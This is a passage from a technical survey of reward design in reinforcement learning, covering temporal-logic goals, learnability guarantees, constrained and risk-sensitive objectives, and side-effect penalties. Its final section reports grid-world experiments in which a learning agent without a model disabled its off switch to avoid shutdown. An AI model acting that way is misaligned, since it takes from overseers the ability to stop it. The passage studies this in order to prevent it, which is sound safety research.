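The theorem doesn't apply to a designer who knows enough about the transition probabilities to choose a suitable γ. Several published methods translate LTL goals into discounted rewards in this way. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, object that the required threshold depends on these probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. The rewards can also slow learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) finds that many of them do little to encourage exploration, and proposes a more flexible product.

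### Averages instead of discounts

The limit-average reward doesn't have this problem because it gives early steps no special weight. If a machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after the robot reaches the workshop, the expected average reward equals the probability of arriving. Alur and colleagues give such machines for all goals of reaching or avoiding certain states.

Goals about recurrence are harder to recast as rewards. Suppose the robot has to visit the kitchen infinitely often and gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. It can take a door that leaves it in the kitchen permanently with probability 0.9 and in a pit otherwise, for an expected average reward of 0.9 per step. Or it can follow a circuit that passes through the kitchen once every hundred steps, for an average of 0.01. The circuit is certain to satisfy the goal but has a much lower average reward.

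Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the events, here the visits to the kitchen, can represent this goal in every environment. Because its memory is finite, the machine can't distinguish a very long gap between visits from a permanent end to them. They leave open whether a machine that also uses the environment's states and actions could do better.

Le and colleagues proved that, for every LTL goal, there is a finite reward machine such that every policy with the highest limit-average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the goal. The same machine works for all transition probabilities.

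Their construction forms the product of the MDP with an automaton that tracks progress through the formula. With probability 1, every run eventually settles in an end component, a set of states among which the agent can move for ever without leaving. In a component where the goal is achievable, the machine selects one action for each state, such that following these actions satisfies the goal. If a robot can either wait in the hall or go to the kitchen and back, the two rooms form a single component, and the selected actions take the robot from the hall to the kitchen and back. The robot gets 1 per step as long as it follows them and nothing more once it deviates, so its reward doesn't depend on how often the loop passes through the kitchen. If the machine instead rewarded every step in the component, a robot that waited in the hall for ever would collect the full reward.

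This reward prescribes part of the policy, much like a reward for taking the right door in every room. But a program can compute the prescribed loops from the possible transitions without knowing their probabilities, and the agent still has to find the best way to reach a loop. The reward also ranks some policies incorrectly, because a robot that visits the kitchen by a different route satisfies the goal but gets an average reward of 0. However, if a policy's average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum, its probability of satisfying the goal is also within 0.01 of the maximum.

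If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton. Otherwise, it has to record all the transitions seen so far and revise its loops when a new one appears. With 20 possible transitions, this record can take over a million different values.

Subramani and colleagues found that reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards can each express tasks that the other two can't. This is compatible with Le and colleagues' theorem because the two papers study different questions. Subramani and colleagues consider memory and averaging separately and require the objective to rank all policies correctly, whereas Le and colleagues combine memory with averaging and require only that the best policies match.

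### What a learner can guarantee

Even with a faithful reward, a learner may be unable to guarantee good results after limited experience. The usual guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC), is that after some number of samples the learner's policy performs within ε of the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on ε, δ and the size of the problem, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

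Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach the workshop within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "reach the workshop eventually" and "never fall into the pit" do not.

To see why, suppose a robot faces two identical doors. One leads to the workshop and the other into a pit, and each push opens a door with probability p. Until a door has opened, the robot can only guess which is which. After N practice pushes, the probability that neither door has opened is (1 − p)^N, so to succeed with probability 1 − δ the robot needs at least

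N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

pushes. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 pushes if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number fixed in advance is enough. A deadline of 100 steps solves the problem, because a door that opens once in a million pushes would almost never open in time, and the choice would hardly matter.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms for LTL goals. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

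One way round the result is to assume more about the environment. For example, *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) assumes a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. Its algorithm then loses less and less per episode, on average, compared with the best policy. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, calculate how much data is necessary for goals of visiting some states infinitely often. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples for each state and action is

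1/p + B/ε²,

where p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities and B is a bound on the expected time before a run settles into its final pattern. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term, which doesn't arise for ordinary average rewards.

Another option is to settle for learning in the limit, where the learner's policies converge to optimality with probability 1 but with no bound on how long this takes. Le and colleagues showed that this is possible for every LTL goal. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. Round k uses γ = 1 − 1/k and allows an error of at most 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities add up to less than 1.65, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Every policy is therefore optimal from some round onwards, although the algorithm does not detect when it has reached that round.

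Recent work avoids translating goals into discounted rewards and focuses instead on reaching a set of target states, because every LTL goal reduces to that problem in a suitable product. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) have the learner guess in stage k that every non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and collect enough data for a PAC guarantee under that guess. The guess is eventually right, and from some later stage onwards all the learner's policies are optimal. On standard benchmarks, the learner found optimal policies quickly.

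Chang and Bansal's algorithm, Quasar, is even simpler: ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1 and the values of final states fixed at 1 for targets and 0 for the rest. The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on discounting, so they base theirs on the expected time until the run ends. Their proof requires every run to end eventually, but merging each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state gives any MDP this property. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, Quasar stores 4,000 value estimates, whereas a learner that builds a model may need 4 million transition probabilities. In tests, a version of Quasar found the optimal value on every benchmark with far fewer samples than the best model-based method.

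These algorithms assume that the agent can return to the start and try again. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption for goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can ruin. Patrolling is such a goal, because a robot that has neglected the kitchen for a year can still visit it infinitely often. "Exactly once" is not, because the car can't undo an extra visit. Even for suitable goals, a poorly designed product can leave the learner stuck in a machine state, so Kazemi and colleagues design their machines so that the learner can get back out. Their learner reliably found optimal policies in a single uninterrupted run, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

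All these results assume that the agent can observe its state. If it can't, finding the highest probability of satisfying an LTL formula is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) instead presents a search for policies whose success can be verified. The user can stop the search at any time and take the best policy found so far.

### Discounting the logic itself

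Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version of LTL that keeps the formulas but gives each run a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict of true or false. With a discount factor λ below 1, "eventually a" scores λⁿ if a first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does. "Always a" scores 1 − λⁿ if a first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails. The paper proves that every discounted LTL goal allows a PAC guarantee.

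Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, explain why discounting helps. A PAC guarantee is possible whenever runs that agree for long enough must have nearly equal scores. With discounting at λ = 0.99, the scores for "eventually a" of two runs that agree for the first 459 steps differ by at most 0.01. Without discounting, two runs can agree for a million steps and still score 0 and 1.

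Discounting changes the meaning of the goal. With λ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to fall into a pit at step 500 scores 0.993 for "never fall". A robot with a 1% risk of falling on the first step and no risk afterwards has an expected score of only 0.990. The discounted goal therefore ranks a certain fall later above a small risk now. Under ordinary LTL, the two robots' probabilities of success are 0 and 0.99. No run can satisfy the contradictory goal "always stay in the hall and eventually leave it", but a robot that leaves after 69 steps still scores about 0.5, because the score for "and" is the lower of the two parts' scores.

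Alur and colleagues can translate a formula into a reward machine with an ordinary discounted return if all the formula's operators have the same discount factor. If the factors differ, the best policy may need infinite memory.

A fixed time limit also makes a goal learnable, but it can remove the difference between some goals. If a run has a last step, both "keep returning to the kitchen" and "eventually stay in the kitchen forever" are true whenever the robot is in the kitchen at that step. A designer who wants a patrol can avoid this by specifying how often the robot must return, such as at least once an hour throughout a twelve-hour shift. For most real patrols, this is probably closer to the intention than requiring infinitely many visits, which would allow gaps of any length.

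## Trade-offs, limits and risk

Many tasks have conflicting aims. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to be safe, punctual and economical. Writing a Markov reward for each aim is fairly easy, but some sensible ways of combining the aims don't correspond to any single reward. Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem even when there is only one aim.

### Five ways to combine several rewards

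Let J₁, J₂ and J₃ be a policy's expected returns for safety, punctuality and economy, and suppose that the designer is comparing four policies.

| Policy | Safety | Punctuality | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Cautious | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Steady | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Even | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The simplest way to rank them is by a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate define four alternatives.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | Best policy here |
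|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | By w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ | Fast, if the weights are equal |
| Strict priority | By safety, with punctuality and then economy breaking ties | Cautious |
| Best worst case | By the lowest of the three returns | Even |
| Thresholds | By how many returns reach a set level, here 7 | Steady |
| Limit | By punctuality if safety is at least 7; policies below the limit rank lower, in order of safety | Steady |

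Other weights can make any of the four policies the best. Weights of 3, 2 and 0, for example, select the steady policy, as the limit does, but they rank fast above even, the reverse of the limit's order. Ranking even above fast requires w₁ + 2w₃ > 4w₂, and ranking steady above cautious requires 4w₂ > 2w₁ + 2w₃. Together these conditions make w₁ negative, so the reward would have to penalise safety.

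### Why only a weighted sum works

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. If any Markov reward ranks all policies in an environment the same way a rule does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The other four rules therefore have no matching reward, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. Since the theorem applies to each environment separately, tailoring the reward to the environment doesn't help.

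The reason is that the expected return of any Markov reward is linear in the occupancy measure. A rule that depends only on J₁, J₂ and J₃ must rank two policies equally if they have the same three returns, so a matching reward must give them the same expected return. A linear function that stays constant whenever three other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of those three, plus a constant.

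Suppose one taxi policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, and another scores 0 and 10. A taxi that tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected return of 5 for each aim, so its worst score is 5, while each original policy has a worst score of 0. Under any single reward, however, the coin toss is worth the average of the two policies, so it can't be ranked above both.

The taxi doesn't need to remember the result of the toss. Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that every policy, including those with memory, has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless random policy. In each state, the memoryless policy chooses each action in proportion to that action's occupancy under the original policy.

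Under the best-worst-case rule, a reward can fail to reproduce the best policy as well as the ranking. Every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic best policy, so no reward can make the coin toss better than all deterministic policies. The threshold rule has the same problem if both aims have a threshold of 5, because the coin toss reaches both thresholds and each original policy reaches only one.

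The recasting fails less badly for strict priority. In a known finite environment, a large enough weight on safety selects the same best policy as strict priority would, but the ranking is still wrong. Punctuality needs some positive weight to break ties, so a big enough gain in punctuality outweighs a tiny loss of safety. With weights of 1,000 for safety and 1 for punctuality, for example, gaining two points of punctuality outweighs losing a thousandth of a point of safety. As with the penalty for dead ends, the weight needed to select the right policy depends on the environment.

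The theorem resembles one about group preferences that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the taxi example, the three rewards take the place of the members. Skalse and Abate needed a new proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered all lotteries over them. An MDP can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries.

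The designer may be wrong to combine expected returns at all. The taxi that tosses a coin does well on average, but every trip is either dangerous or late. If the designer scores each trip by its worse aspect and then averages over trips, the coin toss scores 0. This average is an ordinary expected utility, and a Markov reward can represent it once the state records how safe and punctual the trip has been. In that case, the only problem is that the original state omits this information.

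A learner can also optimise some of these rules directly, without a matching reward. Skalse and Abate suggest adjusting the policy in the direction that most improves a smooth function of the expected returns. For the worst case, one such function is

Σ Jᵢe^(−αJᵢ) / Σ e^(−αJᵢ),

an average that gives more weight to lower returns. With α = 1, the cautious policy scores 3.27, close to its lowest return of 3. The designer still needs a reward for each aim, but doesn't have to merge them into one.

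### How a limit can reverse a preference

A constrained MDP has one reward to maximise and others whose expected returns must reach a set level. Szepesvári gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show how such a goal can violate the independence axiom. An agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice and receives two kinds of reward.

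| History | Main reward | Limited reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected limited reward at 0 or above. Option A gives RL or RR with equal probability, and option B gives LL for certain. Now suppose a coin toss replaces each option with RR half the time.

| Option | Expected main reward | Expected limited reward | Within the limit? |
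|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| A or RR, with equal probability | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B or RR, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Option A is better than option B because B breaks the limit. After the same change to both, both are within the limit and B has the higher main reward, so the preference reverses. A ranking by expected return can't reverse in this way, even if the reward depends on the history, so adding memory to the state doesn't give a reward that ranks these options correctly.

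Whether the reversal is reasonable depends on the purpose of the limit. If a fleet of taxis shares an emissions allowance, a dirty taxi may be acceptable only when clean ones offset it. But if the limit is meant to protect each passenger, it makes little sense to offset a dangerous trip with a safe one.

A limit on an average can also make the best action in one situation depend on how often another occurs, even if the two never occur in the same run. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, but Szepesvári describes a constrained problem that has none. An agent starts on the left or the right, only its immediate rewards count, and its expected limited reward must be at least 0. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the main reward and subtracts 1 from the limited reward. On the right, it always earns 1 of each. If it always starts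 on the left, it has to stay there. If it starts on the right a quarter of the time, the limited reward from those runs offsets some moves, and its best policy is to move right in a third of the runs that start on the left.

### Putting a price on the limit

The usual reply is that the designer can replace the limit with a suitable weight λ and maximise the main reward plus λ times the limited reward. In the example with four histories, LL and RL are then worth 1 − λ, RR is worth λ, and LR is always worse than RR.

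| Price λ | LL or RL | RR | What maximises the priced reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | LL or RL, which breaks the limit |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | LL, RL, RR or any mixture of them |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | RR, which earns no main reward |

Under the limit, the agent does best by choosing RR half the time and LL or RL otherwise, for an expected main reward of 0.5. A penalty weight of 0.5 gives this optimal value, so the reply is right about the value. But LL has the same value after the penalty, even though it breaks the limit. The reward therefore doesn't favour the right mixture at this weight, and the mixture isn't optimal at any other weight.

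Szepesvári calls the mistake of relying on a fixed weight to trade reward against a constrained quantity "the scalarization fallacy". A problem with a fixed weight is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic best policy, whereas the constrained problem may have only randomised ones. A fixed weight can therefore get the best policy wrong, as well as the ranking of policies.

A penalty that changes during learning works better than a fixed one. The algorithm raises the penalty when the policy breaks the limit and lowers it when there is slack. As in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who adapts, only the right mixture of actions is stable. Szepesvári simulated a problem whose best policy chooses each of two actions half the time. When the penalty adjusted faster than the policy, the policy converged to the even mixture after some oscillation. When the policy adjusted faster, it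 kept switching between the two actions. Almost all the published algorithms of this type that Szepesvári had found adjusted the policy faster.

If the model is known, a planner can enforce limits without adding penalties to the reward. It can solve a linear program in which the occupancies are the unknowns and each limit is one more linear inequality. With n limits, at least one optimal policy randomises in at most n states, so a taxi with a single safety limit needs to randomise in at most one.

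Even that may be hard to defend to a passenger or an accident investigator. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder, and even checking whether one can meet the limits is NP-hard. Szepesvári shows this with a traveller who earns 1 on each departure from the home city. With N cities, the return equals 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if the traveller comes home every N steps, which requires a tour that visits every city exactly once. Two limits can fix the return at this value, so checking whether a deterministic policy can meet them means deciding whether such a tour exists, a classic NP-complete problem.

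Another approach is a safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions before they take effect. The learner can then maximise an ordinary reward, with the filter as part of its environment. The designer still has to build a filter that recognises dangerous actions.

### A sure 5 or an even chance of 11

Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 or nothing, with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, so a reinforcement learner chooses it. A designer who dislikes risk may prefer the sure 5. Economists model this aversion with a concave utility function, one that rises more and more slowly. If a return of x has a utility of √x, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of only 1.66.

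It would be convenient if the designer could build this attitude into a new Markov reward. But Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards put all trajectories in the same order, with the same discount factor of at least 0.5, then

G₁ = bG₂ + a

for some constant a and some positive constant b. Such a change, called affine, has no effect on attitudes to risk. The theorem therefore rules out square roots, logarithms and the other standard risk-averse utilities.

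To see why, suppose γ = 0.5 and steps of types x, y and z have rewards of 5, 0 and 2.5. Endless x, y and z then have returns of 10, 0 and 5. One x followed by endless y also has a return of 5, so it ties with endless z. Under any other Markov reward, this sequence has a return halfway between those of endless x and endless y, so endless z must be halfway between them too to preserve the tie. But the square root of endless z's return is √5 ≈ 2.24, well above 1.58, which is halfway between √0 and √10.

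The example assumes that the steps can occur in any order. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way, each state determines how much reward the agent has received so far. The designer can then write a reward for any transformation of the return. However, the designer must know the environment in detail, and the same reward may produce different behaviour in another environment.

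The theorem also assumes a fixed discount factor. If the discount can vary from step to step, as in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, a Markov reward can represent one common form of risk aversion. Suppose all rewards are non-negative and a total of G has utility u = 1 − e^(−kG), for a positive constant k. For a step t with reward r, followed by a history h,

u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−kr)) + e^(−kr) · u(h).

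This has the required form, with a new reward of 1 − e^(−kr) and a discount of e^(−kr). With k = 0.2, the sure 5 has a utility of 0.63 and the gamble 0.44.

Exponential utility is a special case because the agent's choice about a gamble doesn't depend on how much it already has. With √x utility, it does. Suppose the agent can take a sure 5 or an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, it should take the sure 5. If it has already earned 100, it should gamble, because ½(√111 + √100) ≈ 10.27 is more than √105 ≈ 10.25. The better choice changes when past earnings reach 10.125. If the state doesn't record past earnings, the agent can't make the right choice in both cases, so the failure affects the best policy.

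Some measures of risk also give odd results. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus a multiple of the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward requires memory and always gives a total of 1. This second policy scores higher if the multiple is greater than 2, but an agent that first received 1 then gives up another 1 only to make its total more predictable, so the fault seems to lie with the goal.

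### Adding the running total to the state

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a number called the stock to the state. Without discounting, the stock is the total earned so far plus a starting amount that the designer chooses. If f is the utility function, a step that changes the stock from c to c′ has the reward

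f(c′) − f(c).

These rewards telescope, so their expected sum ranks policies by expected utility. An agent that has already earned 100 gets a reward of 0.247 from the sure 5 and an expected reward of 0.268 from the gamble, so it correctly gambles. For risk attitudes of this kind, the recasting fails only when the state is not augmented. Adding a single number to the state is enough, whereas the general history-based reward requires a complete record of the run.

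With discounting, the stock changes from c to (c + r)/γ after a reward of r. Dividing by γ allows for the fact that past earnings count for more relative to the rewards still to come. The method then requires that shrinking all outcomes by γ leaves preferences unchanged, or more exactly that

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for some α below 1. The reward becomes αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0), with α as its discount factor. For runs without a fixed maximum length, the guarantee also requires f to have a limited slope, which rules out the square root near 0.

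If an objective isn't an expected utility, or fails the condition on γ, no reward can reproduce it even with the stock. One important example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction τ of runs. With τ = ½, the sure 5 scores 5 and the gamble scores 0. CVaR isn't an expected utility, but Bäuerle and Ott (2011) showed that its highest achievable value is the maximum over c₀ of

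−c₀ + (1/τ) · max over π of E[min(c₀ + G, 0)],

where G is the return of policy π. Here −c₀ acts as a target, and the expectation measures how far the return falls short of it. A planner can therefore solve an expected-utility problem for a range of starting stocks and keep the best result. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that if the starting stocks are ε apart and the policy is within ε of optimal, the resulting CVaR is within 4ε of the maximum. With the right starting stock, the reward leads to a best policy, but it ranks the other policies by their shortfall from one target rather than by CVaR.

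The stock also helps when any chance of a negative return is unacceptable. Under this goal, a one in a million chance of a negative return is no better than a certain one. This violates independence, so no reward can reproduce the goal's ranking. But maximising a reward based on the expected shortfall below 0 yields a policy that never ends with a negative return, if one exists.

For other goals, rewards can't single out even the best policy. Suppose a chess tutor should have an even chance of winning a single game against a child, and a certain win is as bad as a certain loss. Under any reward for the result, the expected reward of an even chance is halfway between the rewards for winning and losing, so an even chance can't be the unique optimum. If a run consists of many games, however, the tutor can count its wins and aim to win half.

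### Goals that only need to be satisfied

Some goals require enough of something rather than as much as possible. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of collecting a set number of apples. If the target is three apples, the stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple. Different utility functions then express different goals.

| Goal | Utility of stock c | Reward for each of the first three apples | Reward for a fourth |
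|---|---|---|---|
| As many as possible | c | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly three | Minus the distance from c to 0 | 1 | −1 |
| At least three | The smaller of c and 0 | 1 | 0 |

A Markov reward can't distinguish the fourth apple from the first three unless the state includes a count. The stock provides that count, and the designer can ask the same trained agent for two apples by starting the stock at −2. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various requested scores in this way.

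When no policy guarantees three apples, maximising the "at least three" reward minimises the expected shortfall. Falling one apple short in half of all runs is then as bad as falling three short in one run out of six. A designer who cares only about the probability of success should use a utility of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it.

If the designer wants only a good enough average, maximising the average finds an acceptable policy whenever one exists. The recasting then fails only in how it ranks policies, because it places an average of 9 above an average of 8 even if both are good enough.

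*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues from biology that many goals have this character. An animal has to regulate several quantities, such as its temperature, acidity and water balance. The article concedes that having several drives isn't a problem in itself, because a fixed function can combine them into one number and the state can include anything that changes their relative importance. But the quantities an animal regulates have lethal limits, so a drive is more like a minimum requirement than something to maximise. For example, an animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk below a limit. This is a constrained problem, so it can violate independence, and the best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, with equal odds.

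The argument is correct for a budget that applies to average risk, but it is less clear that animals have such budgets. An animal that reaches a lethal temperature in one run dies in that run, and safe runs elsewhere don't compensate. If the state includes the animal's temperature and energy reserves, a reward for surviving and reproducing can already make it avoid lethal limits and weigh food against danger. A reward can also express the goal of keeping internal quantities near their ideal levels. Ávila Pires and colleagues use a stock for each quantity and a reward for moving closer to the ideal, the same reward Keramati and Gutkin designed for this purpose in 2011.

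### Covering a space evenly

A designer may also care about how an agent distributes its time. Suppose a security robot starts in a hall between two wings, and has to return to the hall after visiting either one. The goal is to cover both wings evenly. If q is the share of visits to the left wing, one measure of evenness is the entropy

H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which is 0 if the robot always visits the same wing, 0.33 if it splits its visits 90 to 10, and 0.69 if it splits them equally.

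Entropy is a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure, while the value of a Markov reward is linear in q. Any mixture of always going left and always going right therefore has a value between theirs, or the same value if theirs are equal. This means no Markov reward on the original state can rank the even split above both extremes or make it the only best policy.

A changing reward can help here, as it can with a limit. The learner can give each wing a reward of −log(share of visits), which is higher for a neglected wing. At a split of 90 to 10, the rewards are 0.11 and 2.30, so the robot should go to the neglected wing more often. At an even split, both rewards are 0.69 and every policy is equally good, so fixing the rewards at these values wouldn't keep the robot at that split. An algorithm can keep the reward changing by treating the problem as a game in which one player updates the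 policy and the other updates the reward. The same approach works for many other curved objectives, including constrained problems and imitating an expert's occupancy measure.

Coverage that is even on average can still be uneven every day. A robot that picks one of two wings by coin toss each morning and stays there all day splits its time equally on average, but it neglects one wing every day. To reward even daily coverage, the designer can add the number of visits to each wing to the state and make the reward the resulting change in an evenness score. This failure therefore occurs only when the state lacks these counts, but adding them makes the state space grow quickly with the number of wings.

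## Goals about what an agent could do or comes to know

"Always be able to return to the start" is a sensible instruction for a robot in an unfamiliar building. The robot can obey it without ever going back, because it requires only that a way back exists. This goal therefore depends on what could happen, whereas ordinary rewards and LTL formulas depend on what does happen. Rewarding the robot for actual returns would be a poor substitute, since it could collect the reward by stepping in and out of the nearest doorway.

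### A reward that depends on the map

Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They define a modal reward as a function

R◇(s, a, τ),

where τ stands for all the transition probabilities of the environment. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards in different environments. For example, an agent could get 1 for reaching a goal state and −1 for entering any state from which it can't get back to the start.

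They show that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does. To prove this, they fix τ and set R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ). They also state that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous". But a vacuous modal reward is defined as one that a single ordinary reward can replace in every environment, so an example is needed to show that sensible tasks are not vacuous.

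Suppose a robot starts in the hall and can wait there or go through a door into the workshop. Inside, it can wait or try the door again. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another, with the same rooms and actions, it locks behind the robot. The designer wants the robot in the workshop only if it can get out. The modal reward is 0 for a step that ends in the hall, and for a step that ends in the workshop it is 1 if the robot can get back and −1 if it can't. With γ = 0.9, two policies compare as follows.

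| Policy | Door opens from both sides | Door locks behind the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall for ever | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the workshop and wait there for ever | 10 | −10 |

For each building alone, a suitable ordinary reward gives 1 or −1, depending on the building, for every step that ends in the workshop. But neither policy ever tries the door from the inside, so each policy produces the same run in both buildings. Any single reward based on what happens therefore gives each policy the same return in both, and can't rank entering above waiting in one building and below it in the other.

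Adding memory doesn't help, because the histories are identical too. Letting the reward depend on the next state as well as the action doesn't help either, because the next states are also the same. It can matter when environments differ, because a reward on next states has an equivalent R(s, a) only for a given set of transition probabilities, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The instruction also isn't a goal in Bowling and colleagues' sense, because it isn't only about what happens.

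Abel and colleagues use a different example to prove their similar result about several environments. An agent moves between two rooms and must take action 1 in the left room and action 2 in the right room. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its current room and action 2 moves it to the other, so an agent that does the task ends up staying in the left room. In the second environment, the effects are swapped, so it ends up staying in the right room. Rewarding the agent for being in the left room works in the first environment, and rewarding it for being in the right room works in the second, but no reward that depends only on which room the agent is in works in both.

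This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Rewarding the two prescribed actions would work in both environments, although Abel and colleagues suspect that for some other tasks, rewards that depend on actions fail too. They do fail for the locking door, but there the best policy also changes from one building to the other. If the designer has a finite list of known environments, Abel and colleagues' linear program can combine the constraints from all of them and either find a shared reward or show that none exists.

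A designer may want a modal goal even when the real concern is what actually happens. Skalse and Abate compare "never enter an unsafe state" with "never enter a state from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable". A robot trained in a simulator on the second, stricter instruction keeps its distance from danger, so it has some protection if the simulator underestimates a risk.

### Penalties for closing off options

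The best-studied modal goals concern side effects. A robot that carries a box across a room shouldn't break vases on the way, but no designer can list everything it might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead penalise the agent for making states harder to reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

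reach(x, y) = max over π of E[δᴺ],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and δ is a discount factor of at most 1. If δ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state z is

d(s, z) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(z, x) − reach(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states x and |S| is their number. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β · d(s, z), and the designer chooses the weight β.

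Suppose a room contains ten vases that the robot can break but not repair. With δ = 1, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one vase, because half of all states become unreachable. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline state, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking all ten. Relative reachability penalises each additional break, but by a shrinking amount. The second vase adds 0.25 and the tenth less than 0.001, so a robot that has broken nine has little reason to avoid breaking the last. Giving some states more weight, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest for a different reason, could correct this.

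The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If z is the starting state, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause. In a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, it would take the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. If z is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for. It might earn a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt, and then put the vase back because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step. To include delayed effects, they also compare how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

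The researchers tested the penalties with Q-learning in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer path pushes it sideways. The agent took the shortest path with no penalty or the older penalty, and the longer path with relative reachability. With the last-step baseline, relative reachability also did well in the sushi and vase worlds. But the researchers tuned β separately for each world using a hidden score that already counted the side effects, and a designer who had such a score could put it straight into the reward.

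*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) extends the idea from reaching states to pursuing other goals. The agent has a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and learns how much of each it could collect. Any action that changes these amounts, compared with doing nothing, incurs a penalty. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch can do more than one that is shut down. In five grid worlds, a planning agent with this penalty avoided all the side effects tested, including disabling the switch. A version that learned without a model did disable it, because the shutdown came too late to affect a comparison of single steps.

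Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The agent had to create or remove certain cells, and the side effect was damage to green patterns, which did not affect the task reward.

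| Task | Side effects, relative to an agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

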